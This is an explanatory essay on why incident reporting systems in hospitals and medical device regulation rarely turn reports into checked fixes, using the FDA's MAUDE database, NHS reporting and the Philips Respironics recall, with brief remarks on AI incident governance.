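# Why incident reporting systems collect failures without producing fixes, and what this means for AI

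## How a report is supposed to become a fix

Incident reporting means collecting records of when a product or system malfunctioned, caused harm or nearly did, so that someone can find and remove the fault. Reports can accumulate for years without a fix. Philips Respironics, which makes breathing machines for people with sleep apnea and other conditions, received its first complaints about crumbling foam inside the machines in 2010 and recalled them in June 2021. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that over those 11 years the company withheld more than 3,700 complaints from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

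Governments and industries run reporting systems because testing before sale misses some failures. A laboratory can test a product under the conditions its designers thought of, but customers also use it under others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that assessments before release cannot anticipate AI failures caused by unexpected behaviour, deliberate attacks and unplanned uses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes several uses for reports, including preventing a repeat of past harm, spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. Preventing a repeat is the most demanding of these because somebody has to change the product.

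### The chain from event to checked fix

Between a report and a repair lie several separate steps, and different organisations often carry them out:

1. An event happens.
2. Someone reports it.
3. Someone groups the report with others like it and sees a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a new or worse hazard and justifies checking.
4. Investigators find the cause.
5. The manufacturer decides on a change, or a regulator orders one.
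6. The manufacturer makes the change, including in products already in use.
7. Someone checks that the failure stopped.

Suppose a company sells 100,000 portable electric heaters, each with a switch that should cut the power if the heater falls over. In damp bathrooms, a spring inside the switch rusts and the switch sticks, so a fallen heater stays on. This happens 400 times in the first winter. Most owners notice, stand the heater up and forget about it. Those are near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A few heaters scorch the floor, and one starts a fire.

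Hardly any of the owners write to the regulator. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If 20 of the 400 heater events reach the regulator's database, underreporting (the share of real events that never reach it) is 95%.

The 20 reports also arrive without a common label. One owner complains of a burning smell, another of a ruined floor, another of a heater that won't switch off, and a clerk may well file them under three different codes. Reading complaints one at a time makes it easy to miss a pattern. Philips told ProPublica that it had evaluated the foam complaints case by case and became aware of their potential significance in early 2021. It helps to distinguish incidents from failure modes, which are the different ways a system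 goes wrong. The heaters have had 400 incidents but one failure mode, the rusting spring. AI has no settled practice for this. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, and how to count harm from a single model that many products use.

Owners can report that the power stayed on, but they can't see the spring, so an engineer has to get some heaters and open them to find the cause. Medical device regulators have the same difficulty. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, it is especially hard to establish that a device caused an event if nobody has directly examined the device.

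Once the company knows about the spring, it could send owners a leaflet telling them to keep the heater out of the bathroom. This warning would be cheap and quick, but the springs would go on rusting. A fix is a change that removes the failure mode or lowers its rate or its harm, which here would be a stainless steel spring. If the company prefers the leaflet, the outcome depends on whether a regulator has the legal power to insist on more.

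Putting the new spring into next year's heaters doesn't fix the 100,000 already in people's homes. Those need a recall, which is the removal or correction of a product already in use. For software, the correction can be an update that the owner never notices. A heater recall fixes only the heaters whose owners hear about it and respond. Suppose 60,000 heaters get the new spring and 40,000 do not.

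The following winter the database receives 8 reports instead of 20. The repair may not explain the drop. The winter may have been mild, some owners will have thrown the heater away, and people who complained last year and saw nothing change may not bother again. The company could get better evidence by collecting 500 repaired heaters after a winter in damp bathrooms and tipping them over. If 1 switch in 50 stuck under those conditions before the repair, an ineffective repair would leave about 10 failures among the 500, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 1 in 24,000. Zero failures would therefore be strong evidence that the repair works, but the 40,000 unrepaired heaters would still be as dangerous as before. A closure test is a requirement to produce evidence like this before anyone treats a reported failure mode as fixed.

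Each step also takes time. Every extra winter between the first reports and the signal, or between the signal and the fix, means roughly another 400 events with the old spring still in use. Delays can also start before a regulator receives a report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that manufacturers sent 9.1% of some 4.4 million US device reports more than 180 days after learning of the event.

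*Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013) surveyed Dutch safety professionals about a more detailed version of this chain, with 11 steps in four stages. Of the 303 people in seven sectors who gave complete responses, 98% said their organisation had formal arrangements for reporting incidents, and 53% said it had them for evaluating the remedy afterwards. Asked about daily practice, 65% thought their organisation investigated incidents well, 60% that it planned its response well, 51% that it carried the response out well and 38% that it evaluated the result well. The paper multiplied these four shares (0.65 × 0.60 × 0.51 × 0.38 ≈ 0.08) and concluded that organisations use less than 10% of what they could learn.

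That multiplication is rough because the four figures are shares of professionals with a good opinion of their employer's work, and they do not track individual incidents through the process. If the same organisations do well at every stage, as many as 38% could be completing the whole process. Even then, most organisations would fail at some stage. The comments about evaluation are more informative than the headline figure. Respondents wrote that evaluations, where they took place, often established only whether someone had carried out the remedy. In the three companies they studied closely, the researchers found no example of anyone testing whether a remedy prevented further incidents. Researchers have also tended to focus on other steps. According to OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, incident analysis is the step that the literature describes most often.

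### Waiting for reports and going to look for harm

Many systems take both mandatory reports, which the law requires, and voluntary ones. The FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* explains that manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain device problems to the agency, while clinicians, patients and consumers may report them voluntarily.

Mandates usually cover severe harm, which is rare. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. A system that takes in only deaths and serious injuries therefore misses most of the available warnings, which is the main argument for having a voluntary channel alongside the mandatory one. But if the reporting threshold is too low, staff receive more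 reports than they can read. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries formally use near misses to detect hazards, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Mandatory and voluntary reports both belong to passive surveillance, in which the agency waits for people or firms to send something. In active surveillance, the agency searches routine records for signs of harm. The FDA does this for prescription drugs through a system called Sentinel, which draws on administrative and insurance data, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. For the heaters, an agency could search fire service records and hospital burn admissions. This doesn't depend on owners, who rarely complain, but it finds only harm that someone has recorded, so it would overlook nearly all near misses.

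AI companies are unusually well placed for active surveillance because their products run on computers that can keep logs, and many already use automated monitors. Human reports are still useful, however. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Anyone with a database of reports will want to count them. To get from a count to a rate takes two further numbers, the share of events that people report and the exposure, which is how much people use the product (in patients, miles or sessions, for example). The arithmetic is simple:

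- events = reports ÷ share reported
- rate = events ÷ exposure

| Invented product | Reports | Uses | Share reported | Implied events | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 million | 5% | 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 uses |
| B | 50 | 1 million | 50% | 100 | 1 per 10,000 uses |
| C | 200 | 10 million | 50% | 400 | 1 per 25,000 uses |

Products A and B have the same number of reports in the database, but A fails ten times as often. Product C has four times as many reports as either, yet it is the safest of the three. If the owners of product A reported 10% of events instead of 5%, its count would double to 100 with no change in the product.

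The reporting shares in the table are realistic. An estimated 4% to 50% of patient safety incidents in the United States are reported, according to *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*. Wei and Heim cite a much higher estimate for US aviation, whose systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Exposure is often just as uncertain. For most of the device surveillance programmes it reviewed, the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found no reliable figure for how many devices were in clinical use.

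The physician Pronovost therefore concludes in *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems* that these systems cannot measure error rates, compare organisations or track changes over time. *Incident reporting and patient safety* calls the monthly counts that hospital risk managers produce "largely uninformative, except as an index of the staff's willingness to report".

Reports are still useful for finding hazards. One driver's report that a steering wheel came off is enough to open an investigation, even without a denominator. The missing numbers matter most later, when someone has to decide which of several known faults is worst or whether a fix worked. Judging a fix is especially hard for AI, because the failures are often probabilistic and, as Wei and Heim note, developers cannot patch them as readily as security flaws. Suppose a developer cuts a chatbot's dangerous advice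 from 1 conversation in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 while use of the chatbot grows twentyfold. The number of dangerous conversations doubles even though the fix worked.

### Three purposes of a database

People set up incident databases to count harm, to learn causes or to compel action, and these purposes call for different designs.

Counting incidents requires complete records, definitions that stay the same from year to year, and a measure of exposure. Learning from them requires detail and candour, but not most of those things. A dozen frank accounts of near misses may teach an engineer more than 10,000 checkbox forms. Compelling action requires the names of the product and the firm, evidence that can withstand a legal challenge from the firm, and an authority with the power to act on it.

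The sharpest conflict is between learning from incidents and enforcing rules. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both in practice, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. Anonymity encourages frank reports, but it can make a follow-up investigation difficult or impossible. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both learning and enforcement may need separate systems, a confidential one for learning and another that feeds a regulator's audits.

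A mandatory reporting system can reduce harm without teaching anyone much about its causes. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under these laws, possibly because the prospect of having to report breaches deterred careless practices. The same research shows that companies report narrowly when compelled. In states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report such breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole.

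Learning systems have the opposite weakness, since the people who understand a fault may have no power over the product. *Incident reporting and patient safety* quotes a warning from Charles Billings, who helped create the US aviation reporting system, that too many people had expected solutions to emerge just from collecting incidents. The power to order a change usually comes from a law separate from the reporting system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that existing regulators could act on some of the risks that reports uncover without new powers specific to AI, and that reviewing those regulators' authority would help show where gaps remain. Where there is a gap, reports could establish that an AI product failed and even why, but the developer would still decide whether to repair it.

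## Hospital incident reports: many filed, little evidence of safer care

Hospitals took up incident reporting because it seemed to have worked for airlines. The US Institute of Medicine made the case for it in *To Err is Human* (1999), as did England's Chief Medical Officer, Donaldson, and a group of experts in *An organisation with a memory* (2000), a report for health ministers. The group took evidence from aviation and other industries and concluded that reporting in the National Health Service (NHS) gave only a "patchy and incomplete picture" of serious failures. England opened a national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, in 2003. Australia required all its public hospitals to have a reporting system by January 2005.

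In *The problem with incident reporting*, the safety researcher Carl Macrae (2015) argues that hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems but left out the people who act on the reports. Reformers liked to cite the example of a defective orange wire. If someone finds one in an aircraft, airlines everywhere soon check that wire in every aircraft of the same type. Aviation had been investigating serious accidents for decades before it set up reporting systems. Airlines expect reports to be incomplete and often wrong, and treat them as a reason to investigate. An independent safety team that answers to the airline's board usually runs the system, and a national investigator handles the most serious cases. Many hospital staff report incidents to their own managers, who may not want to pass bad news upwards.

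Hospitals also lacked a body with the authority of an aviation regulator. In *Another Look*, the physician Robert Wachter points out that when staff at the US confidential aviation reporting scheme find something urgent, they tell the regulator, which can ground a whole fleet. Macrae told Medical Xpress in 2014 that no existing way of investigating incidents in the NHS had the "remit, capacity or authority" to drive learning across the whole service.

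Charles Billings, who had helped build the scheme that hospitals were imitating, had warned against this mistake. Charles Vincent, a professor of clinical safety research, quoted the warning in his 2007 BMJ editorial, *Incident reporting and patient safety*. He also observed that managing claims and complaints may come to dominate a hospital's reporting system.

### More reports than anyone can investigate

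Macrae mainly criticises health services for valuing the number of reports over the quality of the investigations. If staff keep reporting the same kind of event, the organisation is bad at learning despite their good reporting. Managers nonetheless treat a rising count as a sign of a healthy safety culture. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English figures that Macrae cites, and a hospital learns very little from another report of an ordinary fall. Airline investigators worry about receiving too many reports, because the important ones get lost.

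Wachter's hospital in San Francisco received about 20,000 reports a year, half as many as the aviation scheme received from all US commercial aviation. Wachter estimated that each report took 20 minutes to write and 60 minutes for colleagues to read and follow up. That comes to roughly 26,700 hours a year, the working time of about 14 full-time employees.

Serious reports are also investigated late. In PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011), Shojania, then director of the University of Toronto's patient safety centre, said that weeks or months pass before a serious report reaches the right person and an investigation begins. By then, investigators may not be able to establish who was looking after the patient, and the staff they do find may have forgotten the details. Ideally, Shojania would have a telephone hotline and a team that investigates within 48 hours. Failing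 that, he thought someone knowledgeable should look at new reports within a day or two and pick out the few that need a full investigation, with software doing the first sort where there are thousands.

In Shojania's view, though, the biggest limitation is hospitals' ability to fix the problems they find. A hospital can always issue another protocol or send doctors a memo, but fixing a recurrent problem, such as staff mistaking one patient for another, takes the cooperation of the whole hospital. Shojania doubted that any hospital would manage this even 40 times a year. If that is right, investigating hundreds of incidents mostly produces findings that nobody has the capacity to use.

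### England's database and its replacement

The English database received 612,414 reports in the six months to March 2012, and about 1% of them involved severe harm or death. By 2021 it was receiving 2.3 million a year. NHS England, which runs the health service, shut the ageing system down on 30 June 2024 and replaced it with one called Learn from Patient Safety Events.

The replacement collects reports well. It took in 804,069 incidents between January and March 2026, equivalent to 3.2 million a year, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). All 205 NHS trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services, contributed. The median delay between an incident and its arrival in the database was 0 days, down from 20 in the year to March 2022, because local software now sends records automatically. Coverage outside the trusts is poor, with only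 9.2% of family doctors' practices submitting anything. Trusts and primary care have also been slow to move to the latest set of questions, which 18.3% of their records use.

These statistics cover the number of reports, the harm to patients and the speed of recording, but not the number of hazards removed. The 0-day figure doesn't address Shojania's complaint, which was about the delay between the report and the investigation. Recorded fatal incidents rose by 128%, from an average of 558 a month in the old system to 1,273 in the new one, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report* (2026), but NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. Among other explanations, it suggests that staff are grading incidents less accurately in an unfamiliar system, and that trusts used to check the grades before uploading them. NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE)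 service* still lists better feedback to staff as a planned feature.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), led by Penny Dash, reports that trusts carry out up to 3,000 patient safety investigations a year, or about one for every 1,000 reports, along with some 15,000 other exercises meant to draw lessons from an event. The low proportion is not necessarily a problem, since Macrae and Shojania both want hospitals to investigate selectively. The results are more worrying, because Dash found that the NHS had devoted considerable resources to safety over five to ten years and had seen "relatively small improvements".

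Recommendations pile up just as reports do, which is part of the problem. Dash cites a count of more than 1,400 recommendations from 30 inquiries over 30 years, and found that the vast majority of recommendations to the NHS came with no data on their cost or likely effect. Imperial College London's *National State of Patient Safety 2024* (2024) also found evidence that the NHS cannot keep pace with the recommendations it receives.

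England now has the kind of national investigator that Macrae and Vincent called for in 2014, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body. The government planned to abolish it and move its work to the care regulator, but dropped the plan in October 2026, as the charity Patient Safety Learning reported in *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). Vincent had wanted the new agency to monitor whether hospitals carried out its recommendations, for years if necessary. Because so many recommendations are outstanding, this monitoring may matter more than further investigations.

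### What 43 studies found

*How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies from January 1999 to March 2014. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, and 35 looked at what changed as a result of reporting.

The eight comparisons gave mixed results. In one English hospital, staff had reported none of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to the operating theatre recorded in patients' notes. Reporting worked much better in an Australian intensive care unit, where senior doctors encouraged it on ward rounds. The reports there revealed more preventable incidents than a review of the notes did, at less cost, and included near misses, which the notes left out. But the notes contained infections and cases of unrelieved pain that nobody had reported. The reviewers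 found no strong evidence that reporting does better than the alternatives.

Stavropoulou and colleagues analysed the other 35 studies using a distinction from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. Single-loop learning corrects an error without changing the organisation's policies, goals or norms, while double-loop learning changes those as well. If nurses on a ward confuse two drugs, putting a brighter label on one is single-loop learning. If the hospital also asked why its nurses have no time to read labels, and changed what it expects of them, that would be double-loop learning.

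Of the 35 studies, 33 showed single-loop learning, such as new forms, guidelines or equipment. Ten made claims that could amount to double-loop learning, mostly that the safety culture had improved, but none had enough evidence to support them.

Few of the studies measured whether patients came to less harm. Twelve described staff training prompted by reports, but only one showed that the training had any direct effect. A group of 36 US hospitals and affiliates reported a 26% fall in death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. This is a better measure than most in the review, but the hospitals were running other improvement programmes at the same time and acknowledged they could not credit reporting alone. Other successes were judged by a drop in the number of reports. One was at a secure psychiatric hospital in Wales that changed its staffing at the times when violence peaked. As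 Macrae notes, reports can also fall because staff have got used to a problem or are tired of reporting it. The Welsh result may be more reliable than most, since an assault on a colleague is hard to overlook.

Most of the studies did not test whether reporting protects patients, so this evidence does not prove that it fails to. But the review was fairly lenient. The reviewers included studies for relevance without scoring their quality, and many were departments' accounts of their own improvement work. Reporting also takes a lot of staff time. One estimate cited in the review is equivalent to 1,184 NHS employees filling in incident forms full-time. At the national level, the clearest changes involved medicines, where the authorities could take a dangerous product off the market.

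### Fixing and forgetting

Many failures go unreported because someone deals with them on the spot. Suppose a nurse reaching for a vial of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, nearly picks up one ten times stronger. The two vials look alike and stand side by side, so the nurse moves the strong one to another shelf. That ward is now safer, but the pharmacy still buys lookalike vials and the ward upstairs still stores them together. The next person to restock the cupboard may even move the strong vial back.

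This habit is known as fixing and forgetting. It is good work in a sense, but, as Macrae says, it prevents anyone else from learning from the problem. Stavropoulou and colleagues describe how pressure to be efficient leads staff to work around problems, which hides the underlying causes and makes them part of how the organisation runs.

The nurse's choice is quite reasonable, since a report takes 20 minutes and may achieve nothing. Sehgal (2024), in *What is the effectiveness of reporting systems in promoting learning in healthcare?*, cites a study in which up to 58% of nurses and 62% of doctors named lack of feedback as the main barrier to reporting. Often there is nothing to tell them. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) cites earlier research in which only 3% of incidents had written advice on preventing a recurrence after staff had processed the reports.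 Macrae also sees the opposite danger, that staff will report a problem and wait for someone else to fix it. Ideally they would both report the problem and fix it, but that requires a short form and a reply to those who report.

Hospitals also lose track of problems they have formally investigated. Shojania was surprised at how often they had no system for reviewing the past five or ten years of investigations together. Whether anyone noticed that a problem had come up before could depend on whether the previous head of safety still worked there.

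### Where reporting has led to repairs

The best case for reporting concerns rare hazards, where a single report can be enough. Macrae argues that a patient receiving a drug meant for someone else is enough to justify an investigation. He also cites a 2008 alert as an example of successful learning from serious incidents. England's patient safety agency warned hospitals that hydrogen peroxide in the water supply could endanger dialysis patients, a hazard few dialysis units would have thought to look for on their own. The alert only warned hospitals, and each still had to deal with its own water. Pooled reports can also give hospitals bargaining power. In Shojania's example, several hospitals have the same trouble with an infusion pump and can jointly ask the manufacturer for a redesign.

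There are also good results from individual hospitals and departments, several of which Stavropoulou and colleagues describe:

| Setting | Change after reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, radiation oncology | Physicists hid the treatment fields that a patient did not need | No further reports of treatment out of sequence |
| Johns Hopkins, surgical unit | Awards for staff who reported and helped prevent hazards; removal of high-strength heparin vials | Improvements linked to 25 of 29 awards were still in place at publication |
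| Australian hospital, anaesthesia | New guidelines for two problem procedures | Significantly fewer adverse events |
| UK children's hospital | Two people check each medicine at dispensing | Medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year |
| Canadian hospital, transfusion | Teaching sessions on incompatible blood | No change in the rate of adverse events |

The fixes in the first and last rows differ in how much they rely on staff remembering. The physicists at Johns Hopkins made the mistake very hard to make, while the Canadian hospital asked staff to remember not to make it. The Canadian hospital also printed "please read and sign" in large letters on a form and found that this did not work well enough either.

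Feedback also matters. Shojania praises the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs for thanking people who file reports and asking for their comments on the analysis.

Stavropoulou and colleagues conclude that reporting works best when clinical teams run it themselves. This fits the complaint about authority, because a small team can usually change its own practice without asking anyone. But its fixes may never reach other hospitals. A reporting scheme for a whole specialty can spread fixes more widely. Sehgal credits the scheme for UK anaesthetists with significant success, based on independent analysis of the reports and repeated feedback to the people who sent them.

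## Medical device reports: the FDA's MAUDE database

Hospitals often find faults they cannot fix because another company makes the product. If the product is a medical device, a national regulator such as the FDA can order a recall. The FDA oversees more than 190,000 distinct devices, from surgical masks to pacemakers, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA publishes redacted reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), but manufacturers write nearly all the reports and start nearly all the recalls.

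### Manufacturers report on themselves

The duty to report depends on who learns of an event and how serious it was. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out these rules:

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days |
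| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer only | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty to report | 10 working days |

Manufacturers have only 5 working days to report an event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The reporting rules for facilities don't cover doctors' offices.

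Suppose an infusion pump gives a hospital patient too much of a drug, and the patient survives after a week in intensive care. The hospital must tell the pump's manufacturer, but it need not tell the FDA. The manufacturer logs a complaint, and its staff decide whether the event meets the legal test for a report. If they decide it does, they write the account that the FDA will read. Otherwise the complaint stays in the manufacturer's files. More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to RAPS.

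This arrangement makes sense because the manufacturer knows the design, can take a returned pump apart and hears from every hospital that uses the model, so it should be the first to see a pattern. But it also has the most to lose from finding one. It has plenty of discretion over which malfunctions to report, because its staff have to predict whether a repeat would be likely to hurt someone. Ceross and Bergmann (2021), in *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, found that the manufacturer had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million reports they counted from 2015 to 2019.

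### Reports that arrive late

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date a manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. It covered 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022, of which 13,587 concerned deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 malfunctions.

| Time from learning of the event to reporting it | Reports | Share |
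|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, but that total includes reports without a valid date, some of which may have been on time. 600,497 reports (13.5%) were definitely late. Manufacturers reported deaths late less often (1,004 cases, or 7.4%). Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk ones. The true figures could be worse, since the researchers had to rely on the manufacturers' own dates.

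Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' article *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Everhart told the association that late reports tend to come in batches, with a large proportion arriving in a single month, which suggests that some manufacturers are holding back information.

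Becton Dickinson, whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, gave a different explanation. The company said the reports came from a review of 2 million service records dating from 2018, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020, and not from delayed customer complaints. This may well be true, but it means the company's service files contained evidence of malfunctions that it didn't look for until an inspection prompted it to.

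The FDA could deal with half of the late reports by pursuing three companies. Everhart suggests fines or lawsuits for repeat offenders, and an online form that requires the date on which the manufacturer learned of the event. MedTech Dive reports that the study also recommends warning letters followed by enforcement, and that its authors think the results show that reporting on time is feasible.

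### Reports that never arrive, or that the public could not see

The study could measure delay only for events that manufacturers eventually reported. Estimates of how many they never report are much weaker. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had come across a harmful event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys. The percentages also count people rather than events, so a nurse who has seen ten device failures and reported one counts as someone who reports. The share of events that reach a regulator is therefore probably lower than the two percentages suggest, but the surveys do not give a rate for the United States. According to GAO, the FDA recognises that passive surveillance of devices is inadequate because reports are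 incomplete, late and too few.

From 1999 to April 2019, the FDA also accepted reports under its Alternative Summary Reporting Program that it did not put in MAUDE. It has since published them in separate data files, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. While the programme ran, a surgeon who looked up a device in MAUDE could find few malfunctions and wrongly conclude that it rarely failed. Since August 2018, eligible manufacturers have been able to send quarterly malfunction summaries under a newer voluntary programme.

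In March 2026 the FDA announced a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. The platform would publish reports in real time and replace MAUDE in May. The change may have taken longer than planned, since in July The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as a database with monthly updates. Faster publication would help doctors and researchers, but it would not make manufacturers send their reports sooner.

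### From millions of reports to a few recalls

GAO counted 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 3,788 of them, or 96%, and the FDA did so in 145. The FDA formally requested a recall in one other case and mandated none.

FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year, or 10 to 20 million over the five years. There were 145 FDA-identified recalls in that period, or one for every 69,000 to 138,000 reports.

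This ratio is only a rough measure of the reports' effect. Many reports describe problems that the FDA already knows about, and a well-publicised recall can bring in tens of thousands more. Some of the 145 recalls began with an inspection. In 2023 an FDA investigator inspecting a maker of warming blankets for hypothermia patients found that the blankets had caused skin burns and that the company had not reported them. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December. The ratio also excludes any recall that a manufacturer started after investigating complaints it had passed on to the FDA, because GAO counts those as the manufacturer's own.

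Reports did lead the FDA to act on a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway. The agency wrote to health care providers about the reports in 2022, and two days later the manufacturer advised its customers on what to do if the tube became blocked. But it did not tell them to stop using the tubes and remove them until July 2024, by which time it had received 77 complaints, including some about deaths.

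The FDA has had the power to require device recalls since 1990. It has used this power four times, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and has not used it since 1992. The procedure is slow. Before it can require a recall, the agency must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, order the company to stop distributing the device and to notify users, and offer a hearing.

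Manufacturers nearly always start a recall before the FDA orders one, so the power to order recalls may be working as a threat. But it gives the FDA little control over the details of a voluntary recall. The agency can order a drug company to change a label, but officials told GAO that they cannot make a device manufacturer adopt their recommendations for a voluntary recall. In one case, the manufacturer wanted to rewrite the instructions, while the FDA wanted the device removed. The manufacturer agreed to remove it after emails and several teleconferences.

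Checks on whether a recall has worked are weaker still. Manufacturers may carry out "effectiveness checks" to establish whether customers received the recall notice and are following it, but the law requires these only for mandated recalls. The FDA can audit a sample of customers itself, and it formally closes a recall once it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the device. None of these steps requires anyone to show that the corrected device has stopped failing, so they fall short of a closure test.

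The FDA does not have the staff to do even this much consistently. Officials said they often skip in-person audits and leave manufacturers' progress reports unread so they can concentrate on the early stages of recalls and on the most dangerous ones. The agency aims to close a recall within three months of its completion. GAO allowed 90 working days, more than four months, and found that 74% of recalls took longer, compared with 51% for 2005 to 2009. A late closure does not necessarily leave a dangerous device in use, since the manufacturer may have finished the work long before. The skipped audits are more serious, because without them the FDA has only the manufacturer's word that customers responded.

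### Philips: eleven years of complaints

Philips Respironics' 2021 recall of breathing machines illustrates the risk of a manufacturer deciding for itself which complaints to pass on to the FDA. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reconstructed the years before the recall using company records, FDA data and interviews with more than 200 people. The FDA has published a list of its actions from April 2021 onwards.

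- 2008: Philips began using a polyester-based polyurethane foam, common in sofas and mattresses, to make its machines quieter.
- June 2010: The company found foam particles in a machine that a customer had returned. It kept the report to itself for the next decade.
- End of 2014: The company had more than 500 complaints.
- 2015: After complaints from Japan about crumbling foam, the company repaired ventilators there. It went on using the foam in other countries.
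- 2016: The first known tests for the company found that the foam was degrading.
- April 2018: An engineer wrote to the foam supplier that the material was shedding into the air path of ventilators. The company replaced the foam in some ventilators and left most machines as they were.
- 2019: The company opened a formal investigation.
- Late 2020: Company staff began two health hazard evaluations, both of which rated the risk "UNACCEPTABLE".
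- April 2021: Philips told investors and the FDA about the problem but did not tell customers. The same month it launched a new model with a different foam.
- June 2021: Philips announced the recall, which affected 15 million devices worldwide.
- March 2022: The FDA judged the company's efforts to notify users inadequate and ordered it to improve them.
- May 2022: The FDA proposed an order that would make the company submit a plan to repair, replace or refund devices.
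- November 2022: The FDA announced that some repaired ventilators had new faults. The replacement foam could come loose and block the air inlet, and there were traces of particles in the air path.
- April 2023: The FDA announced a recall of some repaired sleep apnea machines. They had wrong or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them deliver another patient's prescription or no therapy at all.
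- April 2024: A federal court entered a consent decree that required Philips to carry out a repair, replacement and refund plan agreed with the FDA. It also restricted production at several of the company's sites.

Philips disputes much of this account. In its *Respironics field action FAQ* (2023), the company describes the earlier complaints as limited and says that concerns about chemical emissions began to surface only more recently. Philips (2023) also stated that its understanding of the problem was still developing in April 2021. The company told ProPublica that it had originally judged that it did not have to report the complaints, and later handed them over "out of an abundance of caution".

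The company also says the recall overstated the danger. According to its *Respironics FAQ* (2026), Philips had limited data in 2021, assumed the worst case and then began testing with five independent laboratories. Philips says tests on its most widely used machines show chemical emissions within safety limits. Three experts who reviewed test results for ProPublica disagreed, pointing out that the foam had repeatedly tested positive for damage to cells' genes.

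How much harm the foam did is therefore uncertain, but the FDA confirmed to ProPublica that Philips had held numerous complaints that it should have submitted. Late reporting also extended beyond the foam. Philips and other subsidiaries of its parent company have sent the FDA at least 60,000 complaints late since 2010, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *With every breath*.

The FDA had little evidence of the problem. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips submitted 30 reports that it linked to foam breakdown, 8 of them from the United States and none involving an injury or death, according to FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*. That is less than 1% of the number of complaints the company withheld, which was more than 3,700. An analyst would have had to notice about three reports a year among millions. The agency may still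 have overlooked some evidence. According to the Goldsmith Awards' *2024 Finalist, Goldsmith Prize for Investigative Reporting*, the reporters revealed that the FDA had received warnings about contaminants in the machines for years.

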